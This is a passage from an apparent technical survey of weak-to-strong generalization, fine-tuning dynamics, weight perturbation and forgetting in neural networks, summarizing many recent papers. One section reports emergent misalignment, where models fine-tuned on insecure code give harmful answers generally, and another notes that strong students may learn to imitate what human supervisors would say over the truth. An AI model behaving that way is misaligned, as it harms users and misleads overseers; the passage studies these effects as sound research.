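A student with fixed features can only reweight them. Moniri and Hassani also analyse a two-layer network whose hidden weights change, with a target that is the sum of two functions, each depending on one of two perpendicular directions. The first direction is easy to find because its function has an information exponent of 1, while the second is hard to find because its function has a higher exponent. They compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary that is easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning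 that is hard to learn but useful everywhere.

The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels, using a number of examples proportional to d. This step adds the easy direction to its hidden weights but not the hard one. The student's weights already contain the hard direction from pretraining. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, they contain both directions, including the hard one that the teacher didn't learn.

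The theorem assumes that pretraining found the hard direction exactly. The teacher's labels do nothing to preserve that direction, and Moniri and Hassani warn that further training on them could make the student forget it. The theorem guarantees only that the student's weights have some component along the easy direction, which is much weaker than an overlap close to 1.

### Learning what the teacher cannot represent

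A student can sometimes learn a hard feature from weak labels alone. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this for a student that starts from small random weights. Each of their artificial images has three patches, two with signals that indicate the class and one with noise. The two signals can be both easy, both hard, or one of each.

A hard signal is a vector that can appear with a plus or a minus sign and indicates the same class either way. The teacher is linear, so flipping the vector's sign reverses its effect on the teacher's output. The teacher is therefore right on exactly half of the images that have only hard signals. The student has ReLU neurons, so it can use different neurons for the two signs.

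The student learns the hard signals from images that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these images correctly by relying on the easy signal, and the student learns from the correct labels which class the hard signal belongs to. This is consistent with Oliveira and Paquette, whose teacher also fails to represent part of the target. In their setting, the labels contain no information about the missing part because it is uncorrelated with everything the teacher can express. The labels are informative here because the hard and easy signals occur together often enough.

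In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions, 30% of the images had only hard signals and another 30% had both kinds. The teacher reached 85% accuracy, about what it would get by guessing on the first group and being right on everything else. The student's result depended on how many images the teacher labelled for it:

| Images with weak labels | Student's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| 75 | Stays close to the teacher's |
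| 2,000 | Rises above the teacher's by the end of training |
| 20,000 | Almost perfect early on, then falls |

With 75 images, the student mostly memorises noise. With 20,000, it learns both kinds of signal before it fits the wrong labels. Once it fits the correctly labelled images well, they contribute little to the gradient, and the wrong labels start to dominate it. Oh and colleagues prove that early stopping works here, but they support the later decline only with simulations and an informal argument.

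They looked for the same pattern in pairs of handwritten digits, some of which they dimmed to 2% of their normal brightness to make them hard. With a teacher that was about 86% accurate, the student's accuracy was 84.6% with 500 training images, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. Accuracy rose and then fell, as predicted, but this is weak support because the results varied by one to four percentage points between runs.

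### Searching a pretrained subspace with weak labels

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Awano and Suzuki, covers a case between the last two. Pretraining has narrowed the target feature to a subspace, and the student has to find the feature's direction within that subspace over many gradient steps.

The setting is a simple version of reward modelling, in which a network learns to score answers. A vector x with d coordinates represents a question together with an answer, and the true score is a sum over K tasks,

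r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

Each task depends on one feature, a direction θₖ in a known s-dimensional subspace Vₖ. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The goal of fine-tuning is to teach the student one task, the target task. The neurons for that task start in random directions within its subspace, so their overlap with the target feature is typically about 1/√s. For s = 128, this is 0.088, compared with 0.031 for a random direction in 1,024 dimensions.

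The teacher is a small network that specialises in the target task. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the target subspace, and the teacher scores them.

#### Why the overlap grows quickly

Training doesn't use the teacher's score r directly. It first clips r to a narrow range around zero, then replaces it with

y = r·eʳ = r + r² + r³/2 + ….

The r² term matters most because squaring the scores lowers the information exponent, for instance from 4 to 2, as reusing batches does. The overlap then grows at a rate proportional to itself rather than to its cube.

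Transforming the scores makes a small overlap grow faster. With constants dropped, the overlap takes about 62 units of time to rise from 0.088 to 0.5 with raw scores, and about 1.7 with transformed ones.

A search of this kind in s dimensions would normally need about s examples. Awano and Suzuki prove a bound of about s^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly 1,400 for s = 128. The extra factor comes from the few inputs that fall outside the target subspace. Such an input can push a neuron out of the subspace in a single step, so Awano and Suzuki limit these pushes by making every step smaller.

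The bound doesn't depend on d. If s is below d^(2/3), the bound is lower than the roughly d examples needed without prior information, because pretraining has already identified the subspace.

#### What the teacher has to know

The theorem requires a teacher whose neurons are already nearly aligned with the target feature and whose error is at most of order 1/√s. These errors limit the student's guaranteed alignment, so the theorem doesn't show that the student does the target task better than its teacher. The student surpasses the teacher only because it also keeps the features for the other tasks, which the teacher never had.

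By Awano and Suzuki's formula, training the teacher also takes about d²s correctly labelled examples when the exponent is 4, or more than 100 million for d = 1,024 and s = 128. Training the student directly on correct labels with their standard method takes about as many. Training the student on 1,400 teacher-labelled examples therefore reduces the total number of examples needed only if a good teacher already exists.

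#### What happens to the other features

With weak labels, the neurons for the other tasks stay close to their own features if they initially overlap little with the target subspace. The inputs lie mostly in that subspace, so they produce only small gradients for neurons that point elsewhere. The proof also assumes that each other task has many more neurons than the target task, or a much smaller weight in the reward.

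Ordinary supervised fine-tuning behaves differently in the same network. In Awano and Suzuki's version, the inputs vary equally in all d directions and the labels are the correct, untransformed scores. If another task's feature overlaps with the target feature by more than about 1/√s, a constant fraction of that task's neurons align with the target feature. They do so no later than the neurons meant for the target feature, and the other task's feature is lost.

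The old task's neurons turn towards the target feature faster than the target task's own neurons because they start closer to it. If the old and target features overlap by 0.3, the old task's neurons start with an overlap of 0.3 with the target, while the target task's own neurons start at about 0.088. With an exponent of 4, the pull towards the target grows with the cube of the overlap, so it is 39 times as strong for the old task's neurons. Even if the old task has eight times as many neurons, which makes each neuron's gradient one-eighth as large, its neurons still turn about five times as fast.

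This feature distortion is more severe than the small tilts in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments. The new labels contain no information about the old task, so further training on them can't recover the old task's feature.

Awano and Suzuki simulated two tasks with these numbers (d = 1,024, s = 128, an overlap of 0.3 between the features, and 64 neurons for the target task against 512 for the other):

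| Training | Steps | Target task's neurons | Other task's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 10,000 | Overlap of about 0.95 with the target, if they started well | Overlap of about 1.0 with their own feature |
| Correct labels, ordinary fine-tuning | 20 million | Not yet converged | Overlap of about 0.8 with the target feature |

The overlap of 0.8 measures damage, because these neurons should have stayed aligned with their own feature. They could still have overlapped strongly with that feature at that point. When two features overlap by 0.3, a neuron with an overlap of 0.8 with one can have an overlap of up to 0.81 with the other.

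#### Whether the weak labels make the difference

The two methods in this comparison differ in who provides the labels, whether training transforms them, and where the inputs lie. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that the inputs matter, noting that even with the same transformation, ordinary fine-tuning would need at least order d examples because its inputs cover all d dimensions.

The theorem implies that the advantage does not come from the weak labels. The correct scores for the target task satisfy all the theorem's conditions on the teacher, since they amount to a teacher with no error. Correct labels would therefore work at least as well as weak ones, given the same inputs and the same transformation. The weak labels are accurate enough for training to recover the feature, but the result is better evidence for training on inputs from the right subspace than for training on a weaker model's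 labels.

The missing experiment is ordinary fine-tuning on inputs concentrated in the target subspace, with and without the transformation. It would show how much the concentrated inputs and the transformation each contribute to the speed and to preserving the other features.

The input condition may still correspond to something done in practice. Burns and colleagues found that weak labels worked better if the student first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. Awano and Suzuki suggest that this training concentrates the inputs the student generates on the right subspace. They add that it might also move other tasks' neurons towards that subspace, which would leave those tasks' features less protected.

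The paper lists further limits. The target function must be even, meaning it gives the same score for θ·x and −θ·x, which rules out any function that always increases along the feature. The forgetting theorem applies only to one training algorithm, and explicit regularisation could probably prevent the forgetting.

The analysis also leaves out the output layer. Refitting that layer to the teacher's scores would drive the output weights of the other tasks to zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. Their hidden features would remain, but the network would no longer use them. Awano and Suzuki propose a penalty on changes to the output layer but haven't analysed its effect.

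### When the student can copy the mistakes

All these mechanisms work because the student doesn't learn the teacher's mistakes, or learns them late. Mistakes are easier to learn when they follow a simple feature of the input. For example, a teacher might recognise cows by the pasture behind them and camels by the desert. Most photographs fit this rule, and the exceptions form a minority group.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) calculate how a minority group affects weak-to-strong generalization in linear regression on fixed pretrained features. The teacher and student both have features that could solve the task, but the teacher's are more entangled with the background. The result depends on the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data and its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student.

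The following errors come from their formulas for one case, in which the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited weak labels. The groups differ strongly in background, and both are equally common in the test. An error of 1 is what the teacher would have from label noise alone if it used only the relevant features:

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
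|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

In the second row, the student is worse than its teacher, and more weak labels wouldn't help. More surprisingly, balancing the student's data makes the student worse in the last two rows. The student can't represent the background the way the teacher does, so it learns the teacher's average behaviour over the mix of groups it sees. That average is most accurate for the mix the teacher trained on.

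Tests on four image collections with such correlations showed the same tendency. When the teacher's data were heavily imbalanced, the student outperformed the teacher if its own data were equally imbalanced, but this gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the teacher's data were balanced, more balance in the student's data helped. Liu and colleagues trained only the output layers, so neither the theory nor the tests show what happens when the features can change.

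They also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the groups. After the first round, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less heavily. This improved average accuracy over the first round in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the average improvement for each collection was between 4% and 12%.

This problem may be harder with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues note that highly capable models will probably represent human behaviour well, whereas the students in their experiments may have had no features for imitating a small model's mistakes. A feature for "what a human would say" would fit human labels better than the truth does, so minimising training loss would favour it. None of the feature-learning theorems above includes an inherited feature of this kind. In early experiments with different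 kinds of artificial error, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised less well when the errors were easy to imitate, though the confidence loss could help even then.

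## What measurements on trained networks show about transfer and forgetting

Nobody knows the true target feature in a large pretrained network, so researchers can't measure its overlap with anything. They can still test the theories' predictions about accuracy, activations and output probabilities. If the theories carry over to these networks, good solutions should lie close to the pretrained weights, fine-tuning should mostly reuse inherited features, and forgetting should depend on how the old and new tasks overlap.

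### Are good solutions close to the pretrained weights?

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained image classifier separately, then tested networks at points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line, but it collapsed between two networks trained from random weights. The fine-tuned copies had apparently stayed in one region of good solutions around the pretrained weights. The fixed-kernel account predicts this, because if outputs are linear in the weights, any weighted average of two solutions that fit the labels also fits them. But accuracy can stay high along the line even when outputs aren't linear in the weights, so the result doesn't show that training was lazy.

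In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random Gaussian noise to every weight of pretrained language models, without further training, and counted how often this improved accuracy on a task. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the share of perturbations that improved accuracy rose steadily with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Noise that helped with one task tended to hurt others, and this tendency was also stronger in larger models.

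Instead of training a model, the RandOpt method tries up to 5,000 perturbations of its weights, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and combines the 50 models' answers to each new question by vote. For the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods, including the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, on models of up to eight billion weights. It achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining and failed on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights.

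Voting accounts for much of RandOpt's success. Using only the single best perturbation worked substantially worse, and the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison answered each question only once. When Gan and Isola applied voting to these baselines too, their accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose to about 79%, and the gaps between methods shrank as training went on. Better formatting also helped. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers that were already correct into the format the checker accepts, and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

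#### What guessing can find

The linear approximation suggests why random noise can work. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to each weight changes the outputs along an eigenvector of the tangent kernel by about σ√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The noise therefore moves the outputs most along the same patterns that gradient descent fits first. If pretraining has made the model sensitive to the patterns a task needs, both random noise and gradient descent benefit.

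Random guessing is still far less efficient than following the gradient. In a model with seven billion weights, noise of standard deviation 0.001 has a total norm of about 84. A step of length 0.001 along the gradient of one output would change that output as much as the noise typically does. Making many guesses helps little, because the largest of 5,000 Gaussian draws is usually only about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

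In 10,000 dimensions, the best of 5,000 random directions typically has an overlap of only 0.037 with any given target. That is too small for guessing to recover a missing feature, so where guessing works, the model probably had the necessary features already. The success of RandOpt is therefore consistent with theories of how gradient descent finds a new direction, and it suggests that these benchmarks rarely require one.

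#### Noise in the weights or in the outputs

The gains may not depend on nearby weights at all. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the model unchanged and added random numbers to its scores for the possible next tokens (words or word pieces). Each set of random numbers stayed the same for every question. They then selected the best 50 sets and took a vote, as in RandOpt. They also tried voting over 50 ordinary samples from the unchanged model, with no selection. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the accuracies were:

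| Task | Unchanged model, one answer | Weight noise, 5,000 tries | Output noise, 1,000 tries | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

A fixed change to the output scores did about as well as perturbing seven billion weights, even though it adds no feature and alters no internal computation. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose ordinary samples were wrong too often for a majority vote to help. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to seven billion weights. Gan and Isola found the most perturbations that improved performance in larger models, which could behave differently.

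Dufour and colleagues tested more directly whether noise can improve a model's features. They added noise to the weights of DINOv3, an image model with 6.7 billion weights, and trained a new output layer on each perturbed copy. The new layer could have used any features that the noise had made better suited to the new images. On two datasets whose test images differed from the training images, accuracy on the worst group rose by at most one point. Changing only the class scores raised it by five to six points.

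At the noise level used in the language experiments, the linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice of next token. With four times as much noise, it reproduced only 47.2%. This supports the fixed-kernel formulas for small random changes to a fairly recent language model. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that affect the outputs far more, so the formulas may fail after much smaller weight changes.

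#### Whether anyone can pick the good ones

Even if improving perturbations are common, someone has to identify them from limited data. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested whether restricting the search to a few directions could find them more efficiently. The restricted search stayed within the span of eight perturbations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same number of trials as an unrestricted search. Searches along fixed low-rank directions beat the unrestricted search on two of four sets of Countdown problems and lost on the other two. Choosing perturbations by their test scores gave better results, but nobody could do that in practice. Lžičař found no evidence for a unique set of directions that the search could learn from the reward.

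In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran a similar search on GSM8K with 18 language models. They kept the 20 best of 300 perturbations and tested each one separately on new problems, without voting. On average, only about a fifth of the selected perturbations still outperformed the base model, which suggests that most of them had ranked highly by chance.

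### Does fine-tuning reuse capabilities or build them?

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small Transformers whose abilities they knew. Some contained a program that the researchers had compiled into the weights, and others had learned tasks defined by an artificial grammar, such as counting how often a symbol occurs. Fine-tuning seemed to replace an old ability with a new one.

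The old ability usually survived fine-tuning. Simple classifiers trained on the activations (probes) could recover the old answer, and pruning a small number of neurons could restore the old behaviour. A few steps of training on a related task also restored it. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities and rarely changes them.

Quick revival helps distinguish two of the diagonal-network theories. After the reset that Anguita and colleagues use, an inherited coordinate has a zero coefficient but still has large weights, so it can return quickly. In the balanced network that Declèves and colleagues study, a coefficient can reach zero only if both of its weights become tiny, and it would then return slowly. Jain and colleagues' results look more like the reset. But they would look the same if fine-tuning had left the features unchanged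 and altered only how later layers use them, so the tests can't identify a single mechanism.

#### One vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues tested reuse in current language models with a "shift adapter", which freezes the model and trains one vector per layer. The adapter adds the same vector to that layer's activations at every position of every input, so the frozen model must compute any difference between its answers to two questions.

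Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter averaged 74.6% accuracy, LoRA of rank 8 averaged 74.5%, and the base models averaged 62.0%. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter trained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Training all the weights reached 71.8%, possibly because the training settings suited it less well.

Gröger and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model already contains the expertise and only needs to be steered toward it. But in one of their experiments, a shift adapter learned arbitrary rules as well as LoRA did. The rules were a letter cipher and a table that assigned each word an answer, which no model could have learned in pretraining. So a constant vector can store new information for later layers to use, and a good fit alone doesn't prove that the ability was there before. Gröger and colleagues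 therefore count an ability as inherited only if the shift also works on inputs it wasn't trained on.

OLMo-2-7B has published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so adapters can be tested at different stages. After nine billion tokens of text, a shift adapter already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, neither adapter did better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had passed about 105 billion tokens.

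Gröger and colleagues trained a model to answer in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems. After nine billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them, but a shift adapter succeeded with only seven or eight. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. Fine-tuning seems to have built something new at the early checkpoint, so theories of missing features, such as Boursier and Flammarion's, would apply there if anywhere. The later checkpoints fit the simpler case in which the target feature is already available. Most developers fine-tune models pretrained on far more than 105 billion tokens, so the simpler case is probably the usual one for common tasks.

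### Is the recovered change a single direction?

The best-known evidence for a single direction comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in open models with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. They also extracted a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and found that removing it greatly reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other harmful data.

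These results show that a low-rank change is enough and that different training sets can lead to similar changes. They don't directly test the theory of low-rank recovery, because that theory concerns a different kind of direction. A rank-one adapter has an input direction, which determines how strongly each input triggers the change, and an output direction, along which the change moves the activations. The target u in Dayi and Chen's model is an input direction, while the misalignment direction is an output direction.

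LoRA adds ΔWz to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input. Writing μ for the average of z over many inputs, Gröger and colleagues split this into

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The part ΔWμ is the same for every input, and only ΔW(z − μ) depends on the input directions that LoRA has learned. They then kept only one of the parts and measured how much of LoRA's improvement remained:

| What the model learned | Constant part only | Input-dependent part only |
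|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits (a language, persona or format) | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations (such as copying the input) | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules (a cipher and a lookup table) | 74% | 26% |

The constant part is usually enough, especially for traits, the category closest to emergent misalignment. Learning such behaviours hardly requires finding the right input direction, which is the hard part of the recovery problem in the theorems. The theorems may be more relevant to the arbitrary rules, where the constant part preserved the least.

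The input-dependent part of the change also contributes to the gain. On the reasoning and knowledge tasks, it preserved 61% of the gain on its own, and two other ways of removing the constant part preserved 84% and 75%. The two parts are partly redundant, so an experiment that produces a behaviour by adding one direction can't show that fine-tuning used only that direction.

A high similarity between the changes to different inputs is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the 17 tasks, LoRA's change to an input's activations had an average cosine of 0.91 with the mean change, but a LoRA with random, untrained weights reached 0.84, presumably because the activations themselves have a large common part. The two adapters differed much more in the direction of their mean change. Its cosine with the separately trained shift adapter was 0.64 for the trained LoRA and only 0.06 for the random one.

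A shift can also succeed without an overlap close to 1. Across the traits, transformations and arbitrary rules, a shift kept at least 90% of its effect when Gröger and colleagues rotated it by up to 34 degrees (an overlap of 0.83 with its original direction), and half at 50 degrees (0.64). When they rotated one trait's shift towards another's, it lost half its effect at only 26 degrees. Every point they tested on the line between shifts trained from different random seeds also gave good results. A behaviour therefore seems to have a broad region of directions that work, whereas most of the solvable models have one correct direction, up to sign.

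The low-rank constraint doesn't explain these findings. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same weight changes without limiting their rank, the constant part's share of the additions' squared size rose from 90% to 95% on the traits and transformations. On the traits, however, the share of the gain preserved by the constant part alone fell from 87% to 69%.

### What predicts forgetting?

In the fixed-kernel account, forgetting depends on the new task's errors and on how strongly the gradients of the old and new tasks overlap. Nobody can list all of a language model's old tasks, so a predictor of forgetting that needs only the new task would be much more practical. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes predicting forgetting from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task's inputs.

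One experiment trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell whether a digit was odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. A quadratic curve in the divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' output distributions explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Three measures of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%. On language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

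Weight change predicts forgetting poorly, which fits the kernel account, since a long step along insensitive directions changes the outputs little and a short step along sensitive directions can change them a lot. The results for the divergence partly fit too. For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the squared change in the outputs. In the earlier two-weight example, the old input had a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), and any change in the new output changed the old output by 0.6 times as much, so larger changes on the new task meant more forgetting. But an old input with gradient (0, 1) would lose nothing at any divergence. The kernel account therefore predicts a different curve of forgetting against divergence for each pair of tasks, and experiments that vary only the training method within a pair can't test this.

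#### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues used the divergence to explain why reinforcement learning (RL) often damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that someone else wrote, whereas in RL the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model with the smallest divergence from its starting point. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the base model gives one of them 60% of the time, the other 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest always-correct model drops the wrong answers and rescales the rest to 75% and 25%, a divergence of 0.22 from the base model. A model trained to imitate a dataset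 that always uses the rarer correct answer is also always correct, but its divergence is 1.61. The theorem uses the opposite direction of divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in the digit experiment.

Forgetting depends more on which answers the network is trained on than on the training algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on supervised labels designed to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with RL.

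Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap between the methods. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, with GRPO as the RL algorithm:

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
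| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They also credit the model's use of its own current answers with limiting forgetting. An explicit penalty on divergence from the base model, which RL often includes, made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In supervised training, the model forgot little if it generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers generated only once, before training, did not protect it from forgetting. However, Chen and colleagues report that divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments.

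Forgetting can be illustrated with a model whose outputs are a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) solves a similar case exactly. If supervised training uses only new-task data, the best fit gives the old part a weight of zero, because any probability left there doesn't help fit the data. If a fraction of the data comes from the old task, the best weight for the old part equals that fraction. RL with a suitable penalty moves the new part and barely changes an old part that is far from it.

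This explanation of forgetting doesn't rely on features, but it assumes much of its conclusion, because the RL target in the exact solution explicitly includes the old behaviour. It also leaves out the prompt. A language model could stop giving old answers to new-task prompts but still give them to old-task prompts. Whether it does depends on what the two kinds of prompt share inside the network, which the kernel and feature theories address.

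#### How much depends on the training settings

Some of the gap between the methods comes from badly chosen settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated experiments from both groups with lower learning rates and smaller batches. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to use software tools through supervised fine-tuning, these gentler settings lowered its new-task score by 1.03 points, or one question on the 97-question test, and preserved 9.27 points more of its old abilities. When Llama-3.1-8B learned general knowledge, the hardest case for supervised training in the table above, supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings matched RL's new-task performance with essentially no forgetting.

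Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for supervised training on the model's own answers, and found that it couldn't match the new-task performance even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues varied the batch size too, and smaller batches allow more steps in the same number of epochs. They also tested a method that learns from demonstrations through the model's own outputs. It worked across a wider range of settings, but could also cause severe forgetting if they chose those settings by new-task accuracy alone. I think this greatly weakens the claim that supervised training is inherently destructive, though RL still has a practical advantage if nobody checks the old abilities while tuning.

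The fixed-kernel account can explain part of this. With a fixed number of epochs, a low learning rate acts like early stopping, which fits the most sensitive patterns and leaves the rest. But the account can't easily explain why higher learning rates did more damage in the experiments by Rofin and colleagues, even at equal training loss. They also connect forgetting to longer pretraining, which makes the loss sharper, meaning that it rises faster when the weights move. This sensitivity to the weights makes new features easier to learn, as in the kernel account, but it also makes the model lose old features more readily.

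Replay, which mixes old data into the new training set, is the most direct protection against forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more steps, whereas replaying pretraining data allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. Language models can also generate approximate pretraining data for replay.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with RL lost the ability to solve some problems they had solved earlier in the same run, and that replaying successful answers helped. In supervised training, forgetting also depends on where the answers come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from Qwen3-32B and found much broader forgetting in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights than in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. The Qwen3 model's own answers were presumably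 more like the demonstrations. This result fits the divergence account, although the two models differed in other ways too.

#### What happens inside the network

Output divergence doesn't show which internal changes cause forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions. After two epochs of supervised training on science questions, the model still used 59.0% of those heads to answer them, compared with 72.5% after RL. The RL model also preserved more of its old abilities, even though its outputs diverged further from the base model's.

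This result doesn't directly test the law proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues, though it looks like a counterexample. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, while the law concerns divergence on the new one. Their RL run also started from the supervised model rather than the base model. And because they identified the heads from chemistry questions, their measure shows whether the model still solves the new task in the old way. It may reveal little about the circuits behind other abilities.

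*Putting a Face to Forgetting* proposes a more detailed account, in which each feature is a vector φᵢ in activation space and later layers read it out with another vector. A feature can become harder to read in two ways. It can rotate towards other features, or it can fade, meaning that its vector becomes shorter. The paper measures how much room a feature has to itself by its capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

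where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features of length 1 have an overlap of 0.6, each has a capacity of 0.74. If one of them then fades to half its length, its own capacity falls to 0.41.

The remaining mechanism is readout misalignment, in which the feature is intact but later layers no longer read it correctly. If a perpendicular feature shrinks to half its length, its capacity is still 1, but the old readout gives half the right value. Doubling the readout would fix this, but no linear readout can fully undo a loss of capacity. This distinction matches the one between forgetting and distortion in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, which refit the output layer to test whether the old features survive.

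In one experiment, a Vision Transformer learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, each with its own output layer. Its features were tracked with a crosscoder, a network that finds a shared set of features across several versions of a model. The important features of each task faded as later tasks arrived, but their overlap with other features changed little. Rebuilding the readouts from the changed features restored accuracy for the first task but only slightly improved it for the others. Features in earlier layers gained capacity.

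Theories in which inherited neurons change direction but not length would not capture this kind of fading. But the network was small, and crosscoder features are approximations that can vary between runs. Nobody has yet shown that fading drives forgetting in large language models.

The theories also leave unclear which parts of a weight matrix are safest to change. Some LoRA methods start from the largest singular components of the pretrained weights to speed up learning, while others start from the smallest to limit forgetting. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tested blocks of 32 components across the whole range, using an image model fine-tuned on new object categories. Forgetting was highest for blocks at both ends of the range and lowest in between, while maximum accuracy on the new task was similar for most blocks.

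Deleting components one at a time suggested that the smallest mattered least to the old task. But training the smallest components also changed the largest ones, which the method was meant to freeze, because the trained directions rotated into them. So training that starts in unimportant directions won't necessarily stay in them.
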